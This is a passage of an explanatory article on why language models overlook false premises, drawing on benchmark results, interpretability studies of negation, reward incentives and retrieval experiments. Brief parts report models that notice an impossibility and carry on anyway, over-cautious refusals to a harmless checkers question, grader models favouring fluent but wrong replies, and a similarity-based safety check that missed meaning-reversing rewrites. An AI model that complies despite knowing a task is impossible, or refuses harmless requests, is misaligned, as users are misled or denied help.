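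Larger models scored higher on average, but not always. DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored 13 percent, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, scored 78 percent.

More reasoning didn't reliably help. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique based on the benchmark's published data, compared 25 pairs in which the same model ran with different amounts of reasoning. The extra reasoning improved the score in 8 pairs, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. On the scale from 0 to 2, Anthropic's models gained an average of 0.04 points, OpenAI's lost 0.09 and Moonshot's Kimi models lost 0.27.

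Ashita Orbis thinks the grading is partly responsible for the lost points. The judges check whether the answer outweighs the pushback, and reasoning tended to make responses longer, except Claude's. But added length correlated only modestly with lost points (−0.38), so it can explain only a small part of the loss.

In the critique's example, Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning rejected a legal question outright with "There is zero attributable elasticity". With reasoning, it began "This is a magnificent question" and offered a theory. The second response's lower grade looks right, because a user who read it would think the question made sense, although Ashita Orbis takes the response as a sign of deeper understanding.

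#### Objections to the judges and the grades

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is both a judge and the top scorer, but the published grades show little sign that it favored Anthropic's models. It graded them about 0.05 points lower than the other two judges did, and it was stricter by about the same amount over all responses.

The GPT judge is a more likely case of favoritism. It scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other judges did, but it also scored about 0.16 points higher in general, so only roughly 0.1 points looks like favoritism. That is small compared with the gap between OpenAI's average score (0.77) and Anthropic's (1.35).

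All three judges could still favor the same kind of response, and comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal it. They were unanimous on only about 70 percent of the responses, and the Gemini judge used amber only 5 percent of the time. Ashita Orbis calculated a standard measure of agreement at 0.664, just short of the 0.667 usually required for tentative conclusions. A version that accounts for the order of the grades came to 0.796. The critique compares this with 0.8, the usual threshold for firm conclusions, but it is well above the threshold for tentative ones.

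A different complaint concerns red grades, which mean "accepted nonsense". Gemini 2.0 Flash's response to the "Fiduciary Intensity" question began with a statement that this wasn't a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges marked the response red, although it had identified the invented term.

Ashita Orbis searched the red responses for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194 of 3,242, about 6 percent. The true share could be higher, since the same search found such phrases in only a third of the green responses. A broader search that included words like "metaphor" raised the figure to about 25 percent, but those words were more common in red responses than in green ones, so they are poor evidence that a model had spotted the problem.

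According to the critique, some of the benchmark's charts therefore mislabel the green share as a "detection rate", when it measures how clearly a model pushes back. Regrading the 6 percent as amber would hardly change the ranking. Anthropic's average would rise by 0.01 points and DeepSeek's by 0.06, to 0.48.

Ashita Orbis also gives the best defence of the grading. When a medical question contains an invented condition, a response might mention in passing that the term is unusual and then recommend a treatment. The patient may still follow that advice, so what the model detected makes little difference to them.

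A more serious gap is that BullshitBench contains no sensible questions, so a model that called every question nonsense would score 100 percent. There is no sign that Claude Sonnet 4.6 does this, but the benchmark couldn't detect it. It also doesn't measure how often the top-scoring models would reject an unusual but valid question, such as one an accountant might ask about EBITDA.

### Why the percentages can't be compared

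Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 74 percent of the false claims in the test by Sathyanathan and colleagues and gave clear pushback to 20 percent of the questions in BullshitBench. The rates differ because the tests used different questions and scoring. The test by Sathyanathan and colleagues used claims that people can look up, and counted any response that disagreed. BullshitBench used invented concepts in professional jargon and counted only responses that rejected the whole question.

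ChatGPT's results on semantic illusions differ just as much, at 74 percent in one study and 13 to 17 percent in the other. The studies used different questions, different response formats and probably different versions of the model. Hagendorff and colleagues let ChatGPT reply in full sentences, and accepted a reply that corrected the Sagrada Familia's location to Barcelona and then named Gaudí. Cai and colleagues told it either to answer or to reply "wrong", which left no obvious way to both correct the error and answer the question.

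The 69 percent for Apple's model is a failure rate, and subtracting it from 100 doesn't make it comparable with a pushback score. The test that produced it counted a refusal as a success even if the model didn't explain what was wrong with the question, while BullshitBench gives full marks only to responses that clearly identify the nonsense.

Comparisons within a single test are safer. If two models get the same questions, instructions and grading, a large difference between their results probably reflects the models. It is also safer to compare one model's results with and without an instruction to check the premise. Even then, the result depends on which questions the researchers chose, and most of these tests contain far more false premises than people's ordinary questions do. Wang and colleagues found false premises in 13 percent of questions in real chatbot conversations. At that rate,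 a model that fails on 30 percent of a test made up entirely of false-premise questions would fail in this way on about 4 percent of all questions, if the false-premise questions people ask are as difficult as those in the test.

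## Why language models overlook part of a question

BM25 adds nothing to a page's score for a query word that isn't on the page, and ELIZA threw away most of what the user typed. A language model does neither. It receives every word of the question, so if a word has no effect on the answer, the cause must lie in what happens next:

1. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers.
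2. The lists pass through dozens of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and simpler units called neurons adjust the result.
3. After the last layer, the model uses the numbers at the final token to give every possible next token a score.
4. It converts the scores to probabilities, picks a likely token, and repeats the process for the token after that.

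The killer's name in a question about Lincoln can affect the answer only by changing those final scores, and the change has to be large enough to put a different reply on top. Suppose, for simplicity, that only two replies are possible: "1865", with a score of $s_a$, and a correction of the premise, with a score of $s_c$. The probability of the correction is then

$$p(\text{correction})=\frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c}+e^{s_a}}$$

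Suppose that when the question names Booth, the model gives "1865" a score of 9 and the correction a score of 5. The correction then has a probability of 1.8 percent, which is about right for that question. If replacing Booth with Snoopy raises the correction's score to 8, its probability rises to 27 percent. But "1865" is still the likelier reply, so a model that always gives the likeliest one will answer both questions the same way, despite the large change in probability.

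### The word "not"

Models seem to overlook negation in a similar way. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight language models on pairs of questions that differ only by a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be a correct answer to the second question. They took questions from six existing tests, some of them about pictures, and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They analyzed only the questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation.

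The models repeated the old answer in 37 to 71 percent of these cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52 percent, so the problem isn't confined to old or small models. When a model did change its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might answer "Madrid" because it treats the "not" as a typing mistake. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but a model could still assume that the user meant to ask for the capital. Their measurements inside the models are more informative.

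The researchers studied Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, most closely. They ran it on both versions of a question, copied some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. The effect of "not" travelled first to the words that give the type of answer ("the capital of"), then to the final token. In the middle layers, it shifted the numbers at that token in much the same direction regardless of the question's topic. Subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases.

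Three things changed in the later layers:

- Attention heads that fetch "Madrid" by way of the word "Spain" became weaker.
- Other heads raised the scores of cities in general.
- Certain neurons raised the scores of a few favourite answers, such as "Paris".

None of these steps reliably uses the original answer to decide what to exclude. The neurons promoted similar favourites even when the original answers differed, which is a problem when the favourite is the answer the question rules out. Gemma changed its answer 53 percent of the time when its favourite differed from the original answer, but only 34 percent of the time when they were the same.

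Even when the model wrongly repeated its original answer, the word "not" had some effect. In those cases, adding "not" to the question reduced the share of attention that one attention head in layer 31 gave to words like "Spain" from 38.1 to 17.2 percent. When the model changed its answer, the share fell from 36.3 to 8.6 percent. The models also repeated their original answers more often when they had been more confident in them, as the simple calculation with scores would predict.

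Yoon and colleagues conclude that the correction is present in these cases but too weak. They tested this on some of the failures by doubling the changes in the selected neurons and cutting off what the selected heads fetched from words like "Spain". The model still repeated its answer in 57.6 percent of them. Weak correction therefore explains a good part of the failures, but the components they identified don't account for most of them.

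They also used the idea to design a training method. It starts from the scores that a model gives to the ordinary and the negated question, and exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\text{target}=\text{ordinary}+\beta\,(\text{negated}-\text{ordinary})$$

Suppose that "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 for the ordinary question, and that adding "not" changes these to 8 and 7, so Madrid still scores higher. Setting $\beta$ to 2 doubles the changes, which gives targets of 6 for Madrid and 8 for Paris, and training moves the model towards them. The method picks a larger $\beta$ when the original answer had a bigger lead. After this training, Gemma changed its answer in 96.6 percent of cases on the test it had trained on, up from 58.1, and in 85.0 percent on the other five tests, up from 46.9. Its performance on general tests hardly changed.

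Ordinary training on examples raised the rate about as much, but the model learned a shortcut of repeating the same few alternatives. When the answer it had to avoid was the one it gave most often, it changed its answer only 18.8 percent of the time, less often than before training.

A question about Snoopy and Lincoln differs from these because it has no correct direct answer, so the model has to produce a different kind of reply. The negated question has many correct answers, and the model only needs to name a different city. Snoopy's name may lower the score of "1865" too little to change the answer, but experiments on "not" can't establish that.

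### Familiar sentence patterns

A language model can also take its answer partly from a sentence's grammatical pattern. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a past participle. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same sequence and means nothing, yet in the paper's example a model answered "France".

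The example proves little by itself, because "Paris" might be enough to produce "France" in any sentence. To separate the pattern from the meaning, Shaib and colleagues further trained OLMo 2, a family of open models, on 21,606 sentences about facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact had its own pattern, so one pattern always went with countries, for instance, and another with genres. They then tested the models by having them complete five versions of each sentence. They also swapped the patterns, so that a question about a country might come in the pattern for genres.

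The table gives examples for Paris and France, with the share of correct completions over all types of fact for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters:

| Version | Example | Usual pattern for the subject | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with… | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to… | 93% | 42% |
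| Opposites | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with… | 93% | 56% |
| Scrambled words | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under… | 13% | 24% |
| New sentence structure | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and… | 84% | 50% |

The model had learned to associate Paris with France, but it often failed to produce "France" when the sentence had a pattern from another subject. If the name alone had determined the answer, the results would have been about the same for both patterns. Replacing words with their opposites made no difference as long as the usual pattern stayed in place. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had linked sentence patterns to subjects, and that this link can override a sentence's meaning.

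The scrambled sentences are evidence against a strong version of this claim. They kept the usual pattern, but the model completed only 13 percent of them correctly, and the smaller models completed 22 and 24 percent. A pattern seems to work only in a more or less sensible sentence, so "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is an exception, at least for models trained in this way.

The result for opposites is also less striking than it looks. To "lack" a "detachment" is to be attached, so the two changes in the example roughly cancel out and "France" is still a fair completion. Another sentence, with "Common ignorance suggests" and "rarely connects to", does reverse the meaning. Some of the supposed errors are also sensible answers. One model had to complete a sentence about an association "linking Catalonia with its corresponding". It answered "province", which was counted as wrong because the expected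 answer was "Spain".

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in finished models by having them label short posts as positive, negative or neutral. With synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69 percent on familiar patterns and 36 percent on unfamiliar ones. They didn't know which patterns were in GPT-4o's training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar for a given post if the model had labelled the post correctly with it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. A model will tend to do worse on slight variations of prompts it has already got wrong, whatever the reason, so some of the gap comes from the method. They didn't test any reasoning models.

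Sentence patterns could help explain the stranger answers to absurd questions, such as the date GPT-3 gave for moving the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt.

### Familiar names

Some models contain an internal signal for whether they recognise a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found this signal with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal numbers into many simpler patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Some patterns became active for athletes or films that the model could recall facts about, and others for those it couldn't.

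The signal affects whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for unknown names, the model refused to answer questions about known people and films. When they strengthened the pattern for known names, it invented details about unknown ones instead of declining to answer. The researchers had found these patterns in the model before it was trained as a chatbot, and the same patterns controlled refusals in the chatbot. This suggests that the later training made use of an existing signal.

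These experiments tested unknown names, so they aren't evidence about false premises, but they do suggest a hypothesis. A model that relies on name recognition to decide whether to answer could miss a false connection between Snoopy and Abraham Lincoln, because both names are very famous and the error is only in how the question connects them.

A minimal pair could test this. One question would ask when Snoopy assassinated Lincoln, and the other would replace Snoopy with an invented name. If the model declines the question with the invented name more often, then recognising the name probably makes it less likely to challenge the premise. If it corrects both, it must be using something else, such as its knowledge of who killed Lincoln. Lee Harvey Oswald would again be a harder test than Snoopy.

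### Numbers and other distractions

In 2026 a question about a car wash became a popular way to trick language models. The user wants to have a car washed, says the car wash is 50 metres from home, and asks whether to drive or walk. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) quotes Gemini and DeepSeek recommending a walk, on the grounds that driving such a short distance is inefficient. One of the replies also described the question as trickier than it sounded.

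The question has a correct direct answer and no false presupposition. A model that answers "walk" has overlooked the purpose of the trip. Without that purpose, the question is only whether to drive or walk 50 metres, and "walk" is good advice.

Wu and colleagues built a test of 1,145 tasks for the same kind of mistake. Each task contains an impossibility and numbers that could lead the model to calculate something. A task might involve carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water, buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. A model passes if it identifies the impossibility and doesn't carry out the task.

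The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8 percent of the tasks, and eight models passed fewer than 30 percent. The table divides the responses of seven models into three groups. The last column is calculated from the others, and gives the share that went ahead among responses that noticed the problem:

| Model | Rejected the task | Didn't notice the problem | Noticed it and went ahead | Went ahead after noticing |
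|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 31.1% | 13.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 32.4% | 21.7% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 49.4% | 22.9% | 45% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 28.6% | 44.0% | 62% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 33.2% | 42.4% | 64% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 59.7% | 16.1% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 51.8% | 33.2% | 70% |

GLM-5.1 missed the problem less often than Claude Opus 4.7 but passed half as many tasks, because it so often pointed out the impossibility and then carried on. Wu and colleagues report higher rates of proceeding after identifying the problem, such as 86 percent for GLM-5.1. But their index excludes responses that identified the problem and rejected the task, and it is hard to reconcile with the shares in the table.

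None of these figures estimates how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. Wu and colleagues wrote the tasks with the help of language models, tested them on a strong reasoning model, kept the versions it failed, and rewrote tasks it passed too easily.

They argue that the numbers cause the failures, and found that models failed more often on tasks with more numbers. But those tasks may also differ in length or difficulty. A more direct test would ask the same question with and without the numbers. For the car wash, that means removing "50 metres" and asking only whether to drive or walk there. If the model then answers "drive", the distance caused the failure. If it still answers "walk", the more likely cause is that the model doesn't connect washing a car with bringing it along, or that it has learned to recommend walking.

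### Rewards for answering

A model could also answer despite having evidence against a premise, because its training rewarded answers. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right raises the expected score.

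The test can discourage guessing by taking away $k$ points for a wrong answer. The average score for a guess is then

$$p-k(1-p)$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $k/(1+k)$. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent sure, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is more than 75 percent sure.

The calculation is slightly different for false premises, because an objection can also be right or wrong. Suppose a model can correctly state when Lincoln died, but assigns a 30 percent probability to the question having a false premise. If the test gives one point for the right reply and nothing otherwise, a direct answer scores 0.7 points on average and an objection scores 0.3. Answering is the better choice until the probability of a false premise passes 50 percent. If the test contains no false-premise questions, an objection never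 scores, and training on such a test would teach the model not to object.

By this reasoning, rewards should matter most for questions that are only slightly suspicious, such as the one about Edison and the telephone. For the question about Snoopy, a model that used its knowledge would give the premise almost no chance of being true. Even the simplest scoring would then score an objection higher than an answer, unless the grader missed the false premise and marked "1865" as correct.

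Graders do make mistakes. Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second network that scores replies, and researchers test reward models on sets of replies with labels for which is better. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in four tests of this kind and three sets of multiple-choice questions. They used a formula from educational testing for the probability that a model agrees with the label:

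$$P=c+(d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a$ sets how sharply agreement changes with ability. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, so agreement moves from $c$ for very weak models to $d$ for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted the formula to each question twice, once with $d$ fixed at 1 and once with $d$ fixed at 0. If 0 fitted better, stronger models agreed with the label less often than weaker ones, and the label was suspect.

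With responses from 114 models, the method flagged 874 of 19,164 questions, or about 5 percent. Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 as a judge, and it rated 81 percent of the flagged questions' labels wrong or debatable, compared with 3 percent of the rest. For one question about business etiquette in Japan, the label ranks a reply covering hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality below one claiming that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings there, so a reward model that agreed with the label would reward a made-up claim.

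The flagged share was highest, at 32 percent, in a set of difficult chat questions. Its designers had paired short, accurate replies with longer ones that contained deliberate factual errors, and labelled the short replies as better. Land and Bikel suggest that a short reply can be so much less useful that the error in the longer one matters less. But strong models, including those used as judges, may also be too forgiving of errors in a detailed reply. If so, these labels are often right, and the graders are wrongly favouring fluent replies that contain errors.

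Another item asks "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" Both replies refuse to help with violence, although one adds that it could give advice on the game. This is a clear case of keyword matching, because both replies respond mainly to "beat my wife" and give little weight to "in checkers." The designers produced some of the refusals in this set by giving a model over-cautious instructions, so these replies may not be typical. Neither reply answers the question, so a grader choosing between them can't reward an answer.

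This evidence does not show that rewards cause models to accept false premises. The audit covers tests rather than training data, and most of its questions have nothing to do with false premises. An experiment could test this by training two copies of one model on the same questions and giving one copy an extra penalty for accepting a false premise. If rewards are the cause, the penalized copy should object more often to new false-premise questions but no more often to sound ones.

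### Missing knowledge, unused knowledge and compliance

When a model answers "1865" to the question about Oswald and Lincoln, there are at least three possible explanations. It may not know who killed Lincoln. It may know but not use that knowledge. Or it may notice the mistake in the question and answer anyway, as GLM-5.1 often did with impossible tasks.

A wrong answer alone doesn't show which explanation is right. In *Deflating Deflationism*, a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) warn against inferring from a failed task that a model lacks the ability behind it. They use the distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. For example, language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three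 tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to count.

The same paper mentions that early or smaller models often answered "two" to the question about Moses and the Ark, and cites this as a sign that they were matching a learned pattern without checking the facts. But people who answer "two" often know that the Ark was Noah's, and the models may have known it too.

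The distinction between competence and performance can also be too convenient, since a defender of a model could blame every failure on performance. A claim that a model knows something needs evidence from a situation in which the model uses that knowledge.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, turn this requirement into a test. When a model gives a wrong answer, they ask the same question again in other words, with different instructions and with different settings for how the model picks its words, but without adding any hints. They then sort the original error into one of three groups:

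- If any version gets the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, because the knowledge was accessible.
- If no version gets the correct answer but at least one gets an admission of uncertainty, they count it as expressed uncertainty.
- If every version gets a confident wrong answer, they call it a confabulation.

This use of "semantic illusion" is broader than usual because the question doesn't need to contain a wrong word. "Unused knowledge" describes the group better.

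Kim and colleagues applied the test to two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using ordinary trivia questions. Unused knowledge accounted for 62 percent of the errors and confabulation for 36 percent. When they added an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know", confabulation fell to 4 percent and expressed uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 percent, while unused knowledge stayed about the same, at 64 percent. The drop in confident inventions is what one would expect from the argument about rewards.

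The 62 percent probably overestimates what the models knew, because a single correct answer is enough to count. If a model has a 5 percent chance of guessing right each time, it has a 40 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. For the typical question in this group, Gemma answered only 17 percent of the rewordings correctly, and Llama 13 percent. The models must have had real but unreliable knowledge on some of these questions and made lucky guesses on others. Requiring a correct answer to at least half of the rewordings would be a stricter test.

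Rewording a false-premise question also leaves the false premise in place. A model could fail on every version, including "In what year did Oswald kill Lincoln?", even if it knows that Booth killed Lincoln. It's better to ask about the fact separately, as Hagendorff and colleagues did. GPT-3 had the relevant knowledge in the cases they counted as illusions, so missing knowledge can't explain those errors.

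Missing knowledge probably explains part of what Sathyanathan and colleagues found, since their models failed to reject some false claims even when the request was neutral. But some responses supported a false claim after expressing doubt in the written reasoning, which looks more like compliance with the request.

Wu and colleagues retested four models on tasks that the models had recognized as impossible but carried out anyway. When they told the model what the problem was, or asked about the underlying fact without the task, more than 90 percent of the responses identified the impossibility and refused. They conclude that models generally have the common sense they need but fail to apply it. However, they repeated only the tasks on which the model had already noticed the problem, so there was little doubt that it had the relevant knowledge. DeepSeek R1 noticed no problem in about 60 percent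 of its responses. Asking about the underlying fact in such cases would show how many of them come from missing knowledge.

For the question about Oswald, the following results would separate the three explanations:

| Explanation | "Who killed Lincoln?" | "When did Oswald kill Lincoln?" | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Wrong, or different each time | "1865" | A document that names Booth |
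| Unused knowledge | Booth, every time | "1865", with no sign of doubt | An instruction to check the premise |
| Compliance | Booth, every time | "1865", after mentioning that Booth was the killer | A statement that the user wants corrections |

Each question needs a fresh conversation, because a model that has just named Booth will have that name in its context when it answers the question about Oswald. The remedies in the last column are weaker evidence than the answers, because an instruction to check the premise could also work on a compliant model by permitting it to object.

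Unused knowledge and silent compliance are the hardest cases to tell apart. A model that answers only "1865" may have detected the conflict with Booth without mentioning it. The methods that Yoon and colleagues used for negation could help. Researchers could compare a model's internal numbers across many pairs of questions, one naming the right killer and one the wrong killer, and look for a shift that appears whenever the name is wrong. If the shift also appeared when the model answered without correcting the name, they could strengthen it and ask again. If the model then corrected the name, that would mean it had detected the mismatch the first time, but the signal had been too weak to change the answer.

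## Search summaries written by language models, 2024–2026

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. These are summaries that a language model writes from web pages, and they appear above the ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes the model as a custom version of Google's Gemini that works with the company's ranking systems.

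Of 55,393 trending searches run in March and April 2026, 13.7 percent returned an overview written by a language model. The share was 64.7 percent for searches phrased as questions and 9.5 percent for the rest. False-premise questions therefore take the form more likely to return an overview.

### Four places to lose a word

AI search systems usually work in four steps. Google has published only an outline of how its system works, so this example is made up. A user asks, "Why did R.E.M. record its second album in London?" The band recorded that album, *Reckoning*, in Charlotte, North Carolina, and went to London for its third.

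1. The system rewrites the question as one or more search queries. If it searches for "R.E.M. London recording sessions", the word "second" is already gone.
2. It retrieves pages. Those about the third album match "R.E.M.", "record", "album" and "London", so they rank high even if "second" is still in the query.
3. It selects passages. One that explains why the band chose London looks like a good answer to a "why" question. A line that places *Reckoning* in Charlotte would correct the premise, but it explains nothing, so the system may leave it out.
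4. A language model writes the reply from those passages. It usually has the original question too, so it could still notice the mismatch. It could also attach the reasons for the third album to the second.

The result would be a list of true reasons, with a link to a real page, for something that didn't happen.

Step 3 can also drop a "not". *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) reproduces a Google result for what to do after a seizure. It listed holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. The source, a University of Utah Health page, gave these as things not to do, but Google's software copied the list without the warning.

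### Similarity scores

BM25 compares words. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compares the lists, so a passage with "shot" can match a question with "assassinate". The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

The top part multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom part divides that sum by the lengths of the lists, so only their direction counts. Two lists that point the same way score 1.

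This example uses three invented numbers per text. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands, and no single number corresponds neatly to a subject.

| Text | Lincoln's death | Acting | Who shot whom | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question: "When did Lincoln shoot Booth?" | 9 | 0 | −2 | |
| "Booth shot Lincoln in April 1865." | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0.90 |
| "Booth had been a popular actor." | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.51 |

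If the question had the roles the right way round, its third number would be 2 and the passage about the shooting would score 0.99. Reversing the roles lowers that score by less than a tenth, and the passage still ranks far ahead of the other one. This ranking is reasonable because the passage contains the fact needed to correct the question, but a later step goes wrong if it treats the high score as a sign that the question was sound.

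Text embedding models can rate a sentence as more similar to its negation than to a paraphrase. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), Hongliu Cao tested the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". One widely used model gave it a similarity of 0.88 to a paraphrase ("Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity") and 0.96 to its negation. Of nine models, eight scored the negation higher and one scored the two equally. A "not" can affect the score even less in a long sentence. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence of more than 40 words about research grants scored 0.96 against a version with "very well" added and 0.98 against a negated version.

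These examples exaggerate the problem somewhat. A negation changes one or two words, while a paraphrase may change most of them, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of wording from that of meaning. Frias (2026) makes this point in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, after auditing a safety check that compared rewritten instructions with the originals. The check flagged rewrites with a similarity score below 0.60, but it missed all 56 that broke the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. But when Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept as many of the original words, the two best of nine set-ups scored the paraphrase higher 79 to 90 percent of the time. This test was small, with ten pairs of each kind. Across Cao's larger set of sentences, the closest paraphrases scored higher than the negation in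 77 percent of cases, so the polar bear example is one of the worse cases.

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 29 embedding models would score a true paraphrase of a sentence like "The snake bites the tiger" above a decoy such as "The tiger bites the snake". The models failed about 21 percent of the time on role swaps and about 29 percent of the time on negations.

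Embeddings carry some information about who did what, but it's a small part of the score. Even a much better embedding might not change the ranking for the question about Snoopy and Lincoln, because a retriever puts the closest passage first. If no passage is about Snoopy killing Lincoln, the closest is still the one about Booth.

### Training on easy mistakes

Dense retrievers learn by contrast, as *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) explains. For each training question, the model sees one relevant passage $p^+$ and several irrelevant ones, and training reduces this loss:

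$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{p}e^{\text{sim}(q,p)/\tau}}$$

The sum runs over all the passages, and the setting $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity count. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05, the relevant passage scores 0.90, and the only irrelevant one, about gardening, scores 0.30. The loss is then about 0.000006, so the model learns almost nothing from this example. If the irrelevant passage is instead a near-copy of the relevant one with the roles reversed, and scores 0.89, the loss is 0.60. Only this second kind of example, a "hard negative", pushes the model to represent roles or negation.

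SQuAD, which had no unanswerable questions, left a similar gap in the extractive readers.

### Experiments on retrievers and negation

Weller and colleagues built NevIR, a set of 2,556 pairs of documents that differ in a negation or something close to it. In one pair, the first document says that steel replaced nickel in coins except in the United States and Canada, and the second says that it did there too. Paid workers wrote a query for each document, and a system passes only if it ranks the right document first for both queries.

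Guessing would pass 25 percent of the pairs, but in 2023 no dense retriever passed more than 12 percent. They did worse than chance because they tended to rank the same document higher for both queries, which always fails.

Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer systems:

| System | How it works | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | Dense retriever | 6.5% |
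| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Dense retriever | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Dense retriever | 39.0% |
| MonoT5-3B | Reads query and document together | 50.6% |
| Jina reranker v2 | Reads query and document together | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | Language model that sorts the results | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning model that sorts the results | 77.3% |

Three people each tried ten pairs and got all of them right. The systems in the lower half of the table can relate each word of the query to each word of the document, but they are too slow to run on a whole collection. In practice they only reorder a short list from a faster retriever, so they can't bring back a page that the retriever left out.

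Training on negation helps retrievers handle it but makes ordinary search worse. One dense retriever rose from 11.1 to 50.1 percent on NevIR, but its score for ordinary web queries fell to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the version with the best average on the two tests gave 48.9 percent and 0.20. The retrained model was worse at matching exact terms and favoured pages about famous people other than the one in the query, which would be a problem for a question about Lincoln's killer.

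Newer dense retrievers still have trouble distinguishing a document from an edited version that contradicts it. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit documents to support the opposite of a claim, producing about 63,000 pairs of original and edited versions. Where the edit changed less than 2 percent of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 84 percent of pairs. Two recent dense retrievers, Qwen3 and Jina, did so in 58 and 56 percent, close to chance, and the typical difference between their scores for the two versions was 0.01 or less.

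BM25 cannot recognize negation, so its preference for the original documents presumably comes from query words that the edits removed. The originals weren't the correct results either, since the queries asked about a topic and not about one side of the claim. In NevIR, where the workers writing queries could not use a word that appeared in only one of the two documents, a close relative of BM25 passed 2 percent of the pairs. The edits also may not have worked fully, because one of two human reviewers thought that only 58 percent of a sample had fully removed the support for the original claim.

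*Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) reports the same loss of negation in searches for biomedical evidence, and uses a separate keyword search to compensate.

### Rocks, glue and data voids

None of these experiments tested Google's own retriever. Public information about AI Overviews consists mostly of odd results and Google's explanations for them.

Soon after the launch, people shared screenshots of the overview for "How many rocks should I eat?" The question has a correct answer, "none", so in Kaplan's terms eating rocks is a presumption, not a presupposition. Google wrote in May 2024 that practically nobody had searched for this before the screenshots spread, and that hardly any web page discussed it seriously. A query for which the web holds little reliable content is called a data void. A maker of geological software had republished a satirical piece on the subject on its site, and the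 overview linked to that page.

In this case, the retriever found a page that matched the whole question, but the later steps failed to detect that the page was a joke. The advice to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza similarly came from sarcastic forum posts, though asking how to stop cheese sliding off is sensible.

Google argued that AI Overviews seldom "hallucinate", because the system shows only information that top web results support. It blamed the errors on misreading queries or the language on web pages, and on a shortage of good information. It also said that many of the most alarming screenshots were fake. Its fixes included better detection of nonsensical queries, limits on satire and forum posts, and fewer overviews for queries where they hadn't been helpful.

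The rarity of these queries is a weaker excuse than it sounds, because any one false-premise question is likely to be rare when few people share exactly the same mistake. Google had also announced a false-premise detector for featured snippets almost two years earlier.

### "You can't lick a badger twice"

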